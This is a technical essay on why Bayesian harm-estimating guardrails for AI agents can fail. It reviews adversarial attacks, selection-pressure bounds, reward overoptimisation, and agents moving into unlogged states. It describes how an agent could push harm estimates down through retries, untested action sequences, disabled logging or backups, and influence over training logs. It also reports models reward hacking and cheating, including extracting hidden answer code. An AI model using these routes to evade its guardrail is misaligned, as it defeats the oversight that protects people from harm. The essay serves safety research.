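Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the most accurate available inference method, but it works only for fairly small networks. Variational inference is an approximation that takes less computation. In new experiments with four inference methods and three sets of images, none of the Bayesian networks withstood the 40-step attack. On MNIST, the attack reduced the accuracy of a network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from 99.3% to 0.6%, and that of an ordinary network from 99.3% to 1.1%. Random guessing would score 10%.

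A guardrail could also refuse to decide when it is very uncertain, so Feng and colleagues tested whether uncertainty reveals an attack. They mixed attacked images with unaltered ones and let each network reject the images about which it was most uncertain. In their scoring, a perfect detector gets 87.5, one that rejects at random gets 50, and the worst possible detector gets 12.5. Their strongest attack used 40 steps to cause an error and 40 more to lower the uncertainty. On MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60, slightly better than chance. The three methods that need less computation scored between 18 and 27, because they mostly rejected the unaltered images and kept the attacked ones. On a harder set of images, all four methods did worse than chance.

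Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theorem in the infinite limit. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), the preprint of the paper by Bortolussi and colleagues, states that the guarantee holds only for infinite networks and that approximations that need less computation may not be robust in general. Feng and colleagues' experiments show that finite networks can be easy to attack even with the best available inference. The experiments do not contradict the cautious bound for guardrails, because these networks take an average and nothing ensures that their priors contain the truth.

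In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020) tried several attacks that don't use gradients, including genetic algorithms, which repeatedly alter and recombine the most successful inputs. These attacks found errors in approximate Bayesian networks at a much higher rate than gradient attacks did. But Bortolussi and colleagues report that their Bayesian networks resisted gradient-free attacks substantially better than ordinary networks did.

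The closest comparison with an amortized estimator comes from *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods* (2020). It tested full Monte Carlo averaging and a faster method that trains a single network to reproduce the average. Full averaging appeared very robust, but the single network was only marginally more robust than an ordinarily trained one. The later findings by Feng and colleagues cast doubt on the result for full averaging. The single network's poor result is harder to dismiss, because a weak attack would have made the network look more robust than it was.

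### From a posterior to a harm estimate

An attack can succeed against a posterior without getting an action past a guardrail. The attack by Gloeckler and colleagues maximises the change in the estimate, whatever its direction. Suppose a guardrail estimates the harm probability of an action at 0.20. Raising the estimate to 0.90 would produce a divergence of 1.36 nats, whereas lowering it to 0.004 would produce only 0.61. An attacker with this objective would choose the higher estimate and get the action blocked, but the agent needs the lower estimate to get the action allowed.

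In an appendix, Gloeckler and colleagues describe an attack that comes closer to what an agent would want. It minimises the probability that the network assigns to the true parameters, and it strongly reduced coverage. An agent could use the same approach to make the guardrail assign a low probability to the hypothesis under which its action is harmful. The attacker has to know the true parameters, which the researchers did because they ran the simulator. An agent that knew more about its surroundings than the guardrail did might know them too.

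The divergence still limits what an attack can do. If the guardrail calculates its harm estimate from a posterior, the divergence between two harm estimates cannot exceed the divergence between the posteriors behind them. Lowering an action's estimate from 0.20 to 0.01 takes a divergence of at least 0.43 nats. If a defence kept the divergence caused by any small input change below 0.4 nats, an attacker could not use such changes to get this action past a threshold of 0.01, provided the original estimate was right. The defence would do little for borderline actions, because lowering an estimate from 0.02 to 0.01 takes only 0.004 nats.

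Gloeckler and colleagues could also edit individual numbers in the data directly, whereas an agent has to produce its inputs through real actions. It can't add 0.009 to a sensor reading without doing something that changes the reading, though it has more freedom when it writes code. An agent also doesn't have to keep its changes small. The cap on the size of changes in the experiments means the exact posterior should change little, but an agent can rewrite a plan completely as long as the new version still earns the reward. The experiments don't show how many of the errors an agent could cause.

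The Fisher penalty may also protect a harm estimator less well than it protected the simulators' networks. For a network that outputs a single harm probability p from one input number, the penalty is s² × p × (1 − p), where s is the change in log-odds per unit change in the input. For the same s, the penalty is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.01, so it is weak near a low threshold. Increasing β would compensate, but under a very strong penalty the network's output barely depends on its input and stays close to the overall rate of harm in the training data. If that rate is 0.001 and the threshold is 0.01, the guardrail approves every action.

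## How much selection pressure reaches the estimator

An estimate of 0.004 for a dangerous action does no damage until an agent proposes that action. Let ε be the probability that a proposal from the base policy is a missed harm. Selection moves the agent away from the base policy and can make missed harms more common. The increase depends on ε and the amount of selection pressure, and probability theory limits it regardless of how the agent searches.

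### The ratio limit and the KL limit

Suppose selection makes no action more than M times as likely as it was under the base policy. The probability of a missed harm is the sum of the probabilities of all the actions that are missed harms. If none of them grows by more than a factor of M, neither does the sum, so

probability of a missed harm ≤ M × ε.

With ε at one in a million and M = 100, at most one proposal in 10,000 is a missed harm.

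For a trained agent, M is hard to measure because it depends on whichever action gained the most probability, and that action may never turn up in a test. Developers more often track the KL divergence from the base policy, which averages the logarithm of the increase over the actions the agent now takes. The corresponding limit is

probability of a missed harm ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/ε).

It follows from the entropy inequality, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, apply to average rewards. For any function f of the action,

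average of f under the new policy ≤ KL + log(average of e^f under the base policy).

Let f be log(1/ε) for a missed harm and 0 for every other action. The left side is then the new probability of a missed harm times log(1/ε). Under the base policy, e^f equals 1/ε with probability ε and 1 otherwise, so its average is 1 + (1 − ε), which is less than 2. Dividing both sides by log(1/ε) gives the limit on the new probability. If ε is one in a million, log(1/ε) is 13.8, so at a KL divergence of 5 nats the limit is (5 + log 2)/13.8, or 41%.

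An agent can come very close to this. Suppose training scales up all missed harms by one factor and scales down everything else by another, until missed harms have a total probability of p. The KL divergence is then

p log(p/ε) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − ε)),

which reaches 5 nats at p = 0.411, compared with a limit of 0.412. At smaller divergences the limit is looser. At 0.1 nats it is 5.7%, while the most an agent can achieve is about 1.2%, although that is still 12,000 times the starting rate.

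This much is possible because KL divergence is an average over the policy's actions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) points out that raising a rare action's probability from q to w adds only about w log(w/q) to the divergence. A policy that behaves normally 99% of the time and takes a one-in-a-million action the other 1% has moved less than 0.1 nats. For the same reason, even a large improvement in the estimator's accuracy adds little protection. To keep missed harms below 1% against every agent within 5 nats of the base policy, ε would have to be about 10^−220.

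### From one proposal to training on approval

An agent that makes one proposal and accepts the verdict puts no selection pressure on the estimator. M is 1, the KL divergence is 0, and harms get past the estimator at the rate ε.

If the agent instead retries blindly until a proposal passes, M is one divided by the share of proposals that pass, or 100 in the earlier retry example.

In best-of-n selection, the agent draws n proposals and keeps the one with the best score. It can only choose an action it has drawn, so no action becomes more than n times as likely as in a single draw. The KL divergence from the original proposal distribution is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends this bound to a family of divergences whose extreme case gives the same factor of n. The exact KL divergence can be lower, and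 *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which it levels off as n grows. For an agent with 50 equally likely commands, for instance, it can never exceed log 50, or 3.9 nats.

With ε at one in a million, the limits are:

| Selection | Largest factor M | KL in nats | Ratio limit | KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proposal | 1 | 0 | 0.0001% | 5% |
| Retries, 1 in 100 passes | 100 | 4.6 | 0.01% | 38% |
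| Best of 400 | 400 | 5.0 | 0.04% | 41% |
| Best of 60,000 | 60,000 | 10.0 | 6% | 77% |
| Training, stopped at 5 nats | Unknown | 5.0 | None | 41% |
| Training, stopped at 15 nats | Unknown | 15.0 | None | None |

Choosing the best of 400 proposals produces the same KL divergence as training to 5 nats, but the worst case is about 1,000 times as bad for training. Choosing the best proposal spreads the divergence over everything that scores well, while training could concentrate all of it on harms the estimator misses.

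The row for retries assumes that the agent ignores the verdicts. An agent that adapts to them can do better, but only up to a limit. If the same agent received coin flips instead of verdicts, the flips would match the true sequence of k verdicts with probability 1/2^k, so the real verdicts make a missed harm at most 2^k times as likely as coin flips would. This limit is a factor of 1,024 for ten verdicts and about a million for twenty. In the earlier example with 20 details, twenty yes-or-no answers about whether the estimate had fallen did replace about a million blind guesses. An agent that stops at its first approval learns much less, because every earlier verdict is a refusal. An operator therefore has reason to count how often an agent submits harmless variants that it never needed to run.

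Training on approval does not itself limit M. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant β times the KL divergence from the base policy. According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), the ideal result of such training is the base policy with each action reweighted by exp(reward/β). Suppose an approved action that completes the task earns 1, everything else earns 0, and β is 0.2. Then no action becomes more than e^5, or 148, times as likely, and missed harms stay below 0.015%. But if a harmful shortcut earned 3, its factor could reach e^15, about 3.3 million, and the penalty would no longer usefully limit missed harms. The penalty therefore protects against rare harms only if no available reward is too large relative to β.

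Training can reinforce only what the agent tries, so a small ε can delay the first missed harm. Once the agent has found one, its rarity offers little protection. If the odds double each round, as in the earlier example, a harm that starts out ten times rarer needs only 3.3 more rounds to become common.

Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a loophole without doing the task, provides some evidence on this. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a model's sampled attempts exploit a loophole. It cites earlier work in which the initial frequency of hacking helped predict the onset. In its own coding experiments, the same initial model could follow very different paths under different training settings. A simulator fitted to a few reference runs predicted the onset in new runs with a median error of 11.3%. When hacking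 was seeded before reinforcement learning in *Countdown-Code* (2026), it became catastrophic during that training, even in otherwise weak models.

An agent that has learned to exploit weak checks elsewhere may already have a high ε before the guardrail is applied. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, the human working time required for tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate, depended heavily on how it scored these attempts. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded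 those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success.

METR considers none of these figures robust and believes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. The loopholes were in test environments, not in a harm estimator, so the results don't give a value for ε. But they make it risky to assume that a current agent would find a loophole only by accident.

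### Experiments with learned scores

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, reports the standard experiment on optimising a learned score. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score as the "gold" score. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning, and recorded both scores.

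The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

- d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n, and
- d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, this curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at d = a/b, or four times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

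Larger proxies and more data reduced the damage, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a run that reached 5 nats would reach about 20 if it lasted twice as long.

The case against guardrails depends on the assumption that a more capable agent finds the estimator's errors sooner. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is weak evidence against the assumption, because the comparison covered only two sizes, both far less capable than current agents.

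*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Overoptimization therefore does not depend on having one.

Aouad and colleagues studied how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. For each of 128 new prompts, each proxy picked the answer it scored highest from up to 8,192 candidates. The highest gold score rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as their theory predicts. In that theory, the amount of KL divergence worth using grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons,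 so 500 times as much data (300,000 comparisons instead of 600) would justify about 6 more nats of divergence. If harm estimators behave the same way, collecting more data is a slow way to keep up with an agent that trains for longer.

The same rise and fall appears with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a language model trained on medical questions earned reward for meeting a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Its score on a separate medical test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its rubric score climbed to 72%, widening the gap between the two from 29 to 44 points. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

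Bengio and colleagues hope that extra computation at run time will help a guardrail. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cautions that evaluators that reason more are not necessarily more robust to overoptimisation.

All these experiments measure average quality, which can improve even while a rare harm becomes thousands of times more common. A rising gold score would therefore not show that a guardrail is working. None of the experiments trains an agent against a guardrail that approximates a Bayesian posterior, so we cannot apply their curves directly to that kind of guardrail.

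### When a few errors are very large

Errors are heavy-tailed when extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. Majka and El-Mhamdi's result on such errors applied to selection above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed errors also make a KL penalty ineffective.

Suppose the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the base policy. A policy that raises the total probability of actions scoring above t to 10/t adds about 10 or more to the average proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the base policy is about 0.08 nats for t = 1,000 and about 0.00015 nats for t = 1,000,000. A policy can therefore get the same increase with almost no divergence by choosing rarer and more extreme errors. If the probability of exceeding t were e^−t instead, the divergence would stay near 10 nats however large t was.

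Kwa and colleagues call the result "catastrophic Goodhart", where the proxy reward grows without limit but the true value is no better than under the base policy. The same thing happens to an agent that picks at random among actions whose proxy reward is above a threshold, if the threshold keeps rising, the error is independent of the true value, and the error has a much heavier tail. An agent that retries until a guardrail approves is doing something close to this. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty can instead raise the true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues think real errors are probably not independent of the true value.

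They also measured the tails of two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 sequences written by a chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. A direct search found sequences with higher scores, but the chat model would almost never have written them. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the chat model and raise the average reward by only about 0.03.

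Catastrophic Goodhart cannot occur with a bounded reward. A guardrail's approval is bounded because an action either passes or doesn't, so the agent can't earn unlimited reward from approval alone. But bounding the reward does not lower the KL limit, which is still 41% at 5 nats.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

If the true reward rises before it falls, developers could stop optimizing in time. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the turning point geometrically and derives a rule for stopping before it.

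A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. With these frequencies as coordinates, each policy is a point, and the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. Total reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy reward. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, the true reward rises at first. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face, which may lower the true reward.

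In 30,400 data points from small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the true and proxy rewards. Training stops once the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. For example, if that length is 10 and θ is 30 degrees, the cutoff is 5, so a run whose successive segments gain 9, 6 and 4 per unit would stop before the third.

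The rule prevented the fall in every case, but it reduced the reward by an average of 10% to 44%, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than θ, the outcome can be as bad as with no rule.

For a guardrail, θ would be very hard to estimate. Suppose a reward function has 10,000 entries of size 1, and the proxy is correct except that it gives 0 to an action whose true reward is −10. The angle between the proxy and the true reward is only about 6 degrees. The corresponding cutoff is about 10, the size of the missing penalty. The developers would therefore need to know how bad the missed harm is before they could set the rule correctly.

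### Limits on the agent

Developers could also restrict the agent to keep its selection pressure low. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed the quantilizer for this purpose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an agent that makes money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A q-quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by expected value and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy, so the ratio limit applies with M = 1/q, which is 100 for q = 0.01.

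*When to use quantilization* argues that a quantilizer gives the best guaranteed lower bound on the true value if the costs missing from the agent's objective could take any form. The essay's justification is that a teacher may forget to penalise some failures but should not forget mistakes they often make themselves, so the failures they overlook should be rare under the base policy.

A guardrail adds more selection. If one in ten of the quantilizer's choices passes and the agent retries until one does, M rises from 100 to 1,000. The factors also multiply over long tasks, so an agent that makes 25 separate choices with q = 0.01 can make a particular sequence up to 100^25 times as likely. If ε were one in a million in every state the agent reached, the chance of a missed harm over the 25 choices would still be at most 0.25%. However, actions taken under selection can lead to states where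 ε is higher.

Quantilizing limits the agent's capability. If the base policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, q must be about 1/10,000 for most of the chosen actions to work, and the rate of missed harms may then reach 1%. A quantilizer is therefore most useful for tasks that the base policy already does fairly well.

Limiting the KL divergence is more common in practice but gives much weaker protection, as the table shows. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further weakness. The base policy is usually a model that imitates people, and an agent can stay close to the model while behaving completely differently from the people. Suppose humans never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of one in 1,000 because it cannot rule the action out. If an agent always takes that action, its KL divergence is 6.9 nats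 from the model and infinite from the humans. The ε in the limits is the model's probability of proposing a missed harm, which can be well above zero even if no human would ever propose one.

Their theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to shorter programs. One hypothesis is that the human acts normally until some event E happens and maximises reward from then on. If the extra code takes 20 bits, this hypothesis gets about a millionth of the weight of plain imitation. The two make the same predictions until E happens, so no earlier data can change their relative weights. After E, the agent can switch to maximising reward and incur a one-time KL penalty of about 14 nats, whatever the humans would have done. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

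To test part of this argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. The agent earned reward when another model rated the student's replies as positive, and it had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. The first few silences used most of the budget, and later ones used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. Another language model chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons.

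If 10 nats of divergence from the base policy can make a behaviour certain, the base policy already produces that behaviour with a probability of at least one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores the student like this. They acknowledge that their models were too weak to confirm the theorem. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to a guardrail built on approximate Bayesian prediction, although the predictor supplied the base policy and did not estimate harm.

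Their proposed remedy uses the kept set of hypotheses from the cautious guardrail. A cautious imitator assigns each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it. If the set contains the true description of the human, an action the human would never take gets a probability of zero, and any agent within a given KL divergence of the imitator is within the same divergence of the human. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a human for help. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the kept set, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group could lack a hypothesis that matters.

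## States the agent creates

The limits on selection depend on ε, the share of the base policy's proposals that are missed harms. But an agent's actions change the state it acts in next, and ε can be much higher in a state that nobody has reached before. Developers usually judge a guardrail on past data, such as logs from engineers or an earlier agent. Those logs can show how accurate the guardrail is only in the states those engineers or agents reached.

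### Reweighting the old error

A guardrail can be perfectly calibrated on such logs and still fail with a new agent. Suppose the logs contain many actions with an estimated harm probability of 0.5%. The true probability is 0.1% for 95% of these actions and 8.1% for the other 5%, which averages to the estimated 0.5%. An agent that proposes only the second kind causes harm 8.1% of the time, while the guardrail still estimates 0.5%.

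In general, let x be a state together with a proposed action, and let e(x) be the guardrail's error on it. Then

average error under the new policy = Σ p_old(x) × w(x) × e(x), with w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x).

The density ratio w(x) is how many times as often x occurs under the new policy as under the old one. In the example, w is 0 for the first kind of action and 20 for the second, so the average error changes from zero to 7.6 points.

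If x never occurs under the old policy, p_old(x) is zero and the ratio is undefined. The old data then contain no measurement of e(x) at all. Suppose the new policy spends a share m of its time on such inputs, and w is at most M on all the others. The best general limit is

average size of the error ≤ M × (old average size) + m,

because an estimated probability can be wrong by as much as 1. With an old average of 0.0001, M = 10 and m = 0.2, the limit is 0.201. More data from the old policy would reduce only the first term.

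### A combination missing from the logs

Suppose an agent maintains a server. The logs contain thousands of examples of the server entering maintenance mode and thousands of a tool deleting unused files, but engineers never ran that tool after the server entered maintenance mode.

One theory is that tool B works the same way in maintenance mode and causes harm with probability 0.001. Another is that maintenance mode hides which files are in use, so tool B deletes live data with probability 0.6. The two theories make the same predictions for everything in the logs, so the data leave their relative weights unchanged. If the prior gives them 80% and 20%, the exact posterior predictive probability of harm is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.6, or about 0.12. With a threshold C of 0.01, the guardrail blocks the action, and would still block it with ten times as many logs of the same kind.

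A network trained to predict harm from the logs has to extrapolate. Suppose the usual harm probability is 0.002, event A halves the odds of harm because fewer users are connected, and tool B doubles them. A network that multiplies the two effects returns 0.002 for tool B after event A, and the guardrail approves the action. Training never tested the network on this combination, so any error in the estimate went uncorrected.

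Several networks trained in the same way might all return 0.002. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) studies networks that learn to predict from datasets simulated from a prior. It splits their error into a part that averaging several networks removes and a part that remains in the average. Disagreement between the networks measures the first part without requiring correct answers, but it doesn't measure the second.

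The agent can reach this state through actions that each look harmless. It requests to enter maintenance mode, which the guardrail correctly rates as safe, and then requests to run tool B. If this frees disk space faster than the alternatives and the agent earns reward for free space, training will reinforce the sequence.

Developers can improve on training from logs alone if their simulator includes both theories. They can then simulate tool B after event A and train the network towards 0.12. The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues trains on hypothetical questions about interventions. It also requires every future variable to share a causal mechanism with some past variable, on the grounds that the laws governing events don't change. This lets the network apply what it has learned about deletion to a new state, but it doesn't show which of the two theories is right. The training questions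 also have to include the combination of event A and tool B, and 1,000 kinds of event give a million ordered pairs and a billion ordered triples.

Even with exact inference, the guardrail's protection depends on its prior. If the second theory had a weight of 1% instead of 20%, the posterior predictive would be about 0.007 and the guardrail would approve the action. The cautious maximum would still be 0.6, as long as the plausibility cutoff α was below 0.01.

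### When the simulator is wrong

The accuracy of an amortized estimator depends on the distribution it was trained on. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025) defines a network as an amortized approximator only with respect to a particular joint distribution of data, targets and context. Real data rarely come from exactly that distribution, so *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* treats any use on real data as a distribution shift, even before an agent changes anything.

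An agent can make the mismatch worse by creating states that the simulator lacks. Suppose a healthy server goes an hour without a warning with probability 0.9, and a faulty one with probability 0.2. If both are equally likely at first, ten hours without warnings raise the odds that the server is healthy to 4.5^10, or about 3.4 million to one. Now suppose the agent has switched off logging to save disk space, and the simulator has no such state. A server without logging produces no warnings whether it is healthy or faulty, so the odds should have stayed even. Exact inference in the wrong simulator would still give 3.4 million to one, and so would a network that matched P_n perfectly.

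If the simulator is wrong, the network may also fail to match P_n, because the real data differ from its training data. *Reliable amortized variational inference with physics-based latent distribution correction* (2022) tested a trained posterior network on an imaging problem with a half to a quarter as many sources as in training and noise with 1.5 to 3 times the standard deviation. The network made errors, which a further correction step reduced. That step relies on a known physical model of the new conditions, which the operator of a guardrail would not have for a state the agent had just created.

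Some networks perform well even when the data shifts away from what they were trained on. *Amortized Inference for Causal Structure Learning* (2022) trained networks to infer causal graphs from data, then changed the graphs, the mechanisms and the noise in steps. Performance hardly fell when the relationships were linear. In the gene-regulation domain, the network did better under some shifts than on data like its training data. This is encouraging for guardrails that use causal models as hypotheses, although the researchers chose the shifts and no agent was searching for harmful ones.

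In the same experiments, measures of how well the network ranked possible arrows suffered less than measures based on a cutoff. A guardrail uses a cutoff. If a shift lowers the estimate for a dangerous action from 0.30 to 0.006 and for a safe one from 0.001 to 0.00002, the ranking is still right, but a guardrail with a cutoff of 0.01 now allows both actions.

When a simulator may be wrong, one response is to give the data less weight. *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation* trains a single network for a whole family of posteriors, with a setting that controls how much weight the data get relative to the prior. On several standard problems, including a chaotic system and a model of a neuron, the network often matched slower sampling methods. A common way to reduce the data's weight is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1. With a power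 of 0.5, the ten silent hours give odds of about 1,800 to one instead of 3.4 million to one, which is still much too confident when the right odds are even. For tool B after event A, this setting would change nothing, because the data favour neither theory.

### Cost estimates under the policy they constrain

Safe reinforcement learning faces a similar problem. It trains an agent to earn reward while keeping its expected total cost, such as the number of collisions, below a budget. A network called a cost critic estimates the future cost of each action, and the agent learns to prefer actions whose estimated cost is within the budget. The critic's errors therefore affect which actions the agent takes.

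An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated harm tends to pick one whose harm is underestimated, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If ten actions each have a true future harm of 1, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, the lowest estimate averages about 0.54. With a harm limit of 0.6, the agent will usually appear to stay within the limit even though the true harm is 1.

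The error can also spread to earlier states. Many critics learn the cost of an action by adding the cost observed at this step to their own estimate for the next one:

new target = cost observed now + estimated cost of the agent's next action.

If the estimate for the next action is 0.54 instead of 1, the target for the current action is 0.46 too low. The critic therefore underestimates the harm of moving towards the state where it is wrong, and the agent is more likely to go there.

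Experience corrects some of these errors, because an agent that repeats an action whose harm was underestimated eventually causes that harm, and the critic can be trained on the result. Small, frequent harms are corrected quickly. But if an action causes harm 2% of the time, there is a 36% chance that the first 50 uses cause none, leaving the critic with no data to raise its estimate. Overestimates can last much longer, since the agent avoids those actions and never learns that they are safe. Developers can make the critic err on the high side for unfamiliar actions, but it will then reject more safe ones.

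### Retraining after the agent has adapted

Operators of a guardrail can also retrain its harm estimator as the agent acts. They first train the estimator on existing data, and the agent adapts to it and moves into states where the estimates of harm are too low. The operators then retrain the estimator on records of the agent's actions in those states, and the agent adapts to the new version.

Each round of retraining corrects errors the agent exploited in the previous round, but only after the harm has happened. If the agent finds an action with a 10% harm probability and uses it 200 times before the next retraining, about 20 harms occur. This may be acceptable if the harm is a failed software test, but not if it is irreversible. The new data are also one-sided, because they can't include whether a blocked action would have caused harm.

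The agent also influences what the estimator learns from the data. Suppose it runs tool B in maintenance mode 200 times on small test directories, without incident. After retraining, the network may also lower its harm estimate for live directories, where the danger is. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues require that nobody select the training data to produce a particular effect after deployment. They believe such selection would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident, and they leave deliberate attempts outside their analysis. An agent whose work fills the logs has unusual influence over them, even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

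Their design also slows the loop, because the Predictor uses outcomes from deployment only in a later training run. Until then, its only information about recent events is the history in a query, which may be unlike any that earlier agents produced.

### What conformal prediction can guarantee

An extension of conformal prediction gives a guarantee even when a trained model influences which inputs it receives. Conformal prediction uses the model's errors on held-out data to put a range around a prediction. Suppose there are 99 held-out cases. If a new case comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 errors. A range that extends by the 90th smallest held-out error on each side of the prediction therefore contains the true value at least 90% of the time.

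In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) extend this to what they call feedback covariate shift, where a model is trained on data from one distribution and the next input comes from a new distribution that depends on the trained model. They developed the method for protein design, where an engineer trains a model to predict how well a protein works and then looks for proteins with high predictions.

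The method weights each case by the density ratio w. Suppose a simple version uses 99 separate held-out cases with a total weight of 99. A new case with a ratio above 11 then has more than 10% of the combined weight, so a range with 90% coverage becomes infinite. This means the data contain too little information about this input to give a finite range. In the full version, which needs no separate held-out data, the weights also account for how the new distribution would change if one training example were different.

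Fannjiang and colleagues prove that the range contains the true value with at least the chosen probability, for any model and any amount of data. The proof needs three conditions:

- The new distribution never produces inputs that were impossible under the old one.
- The relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same.
- The density ratio is known, or at least well estimated.

In two experiments, they tested how the prediction ranges changed as selection got stronger. In the first, they trained models on 96 to 384 of 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, then sampled variants with high predicted brightness. The ranges were meant to contain the true brightness at least 90% of the time, and for blue fluorescence they contained it 90% to 92.4% of the time. But with little data and strong selection, many ranges covered every brightness in the dataset. In the second experiment, on the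 outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, they had more than 8.5 million labelled sequences. Under weak selection almost no ranges were infinite, but under the strongest selection more than 17% were.

A guardrail that blocked every action whose range is infinite would correctly become stricter as the agent moved away from the data. But the three conditions are hard to meet. Using tool B after event A violates the first, because it has zero probability in the logs. The theorem then guarantees nothing, so the operator needs a separate rule for such cases.

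The agent can break the second condition by changing something the guardrail doesn't see. Deleting old logs may be harmless while a backup exists. If the agent has disabled the backup and the query doesn't mention this, the same query carries a different risk. A protein engineer doesn't face this problem, since choosing a sequence doesn't change how proteins work.

The third condition is also easier for a protein engineer, who chooses the search procedure and can work out which sequences it favours. An operator could do something similar if the logs came from an earlier version of the agent and both versions' action probabilities were available. The environment responds to a given action in the same way for both versions, so the probabilities of its responses cancel, and the density ratio for a whole sequence is the product of the ratios for the individual actions. This product grows fast.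 If the new agent is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 25 actions, the ratio is about 33 million, and the range is infinite unless the operator has an enormous amount of data.

Even when all three conditions hold, the guarantee is an average over inputs. With an error rate of 1%, on average up to 100 of 10,000 proposals may be harmful and still pass. If the guardrail approves only 200 of the 10,000, half of those approved could be harmful.

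*Is novelty predictable?* (2023), a discussion of protein design, points out that the range for a given protein depends on the algorithm that proposed it, as well as on the model and the training data. It presents the method as most useful for choosing a design algorithm or its settings. By the same reasoning, a guardrail may need to treat the same action differently depending on how hard the agent searched for it, and the method may be better suited to deciding how much optimisation to allow than to judging individual actions.

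### Premises with almost no probability

A guardrail estimates a conditional probability, the chance of harm given a premise (the current state and the proposed action). This is defined as the joint probability of the premise and the harm, divided by the probability of the premise. If the premise has probability zero, the result is zero divided by zero, and every value is equally valid. *Safe Probability* (2016) quotes the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who ruled out conditioning on an isolated event with probability zero.

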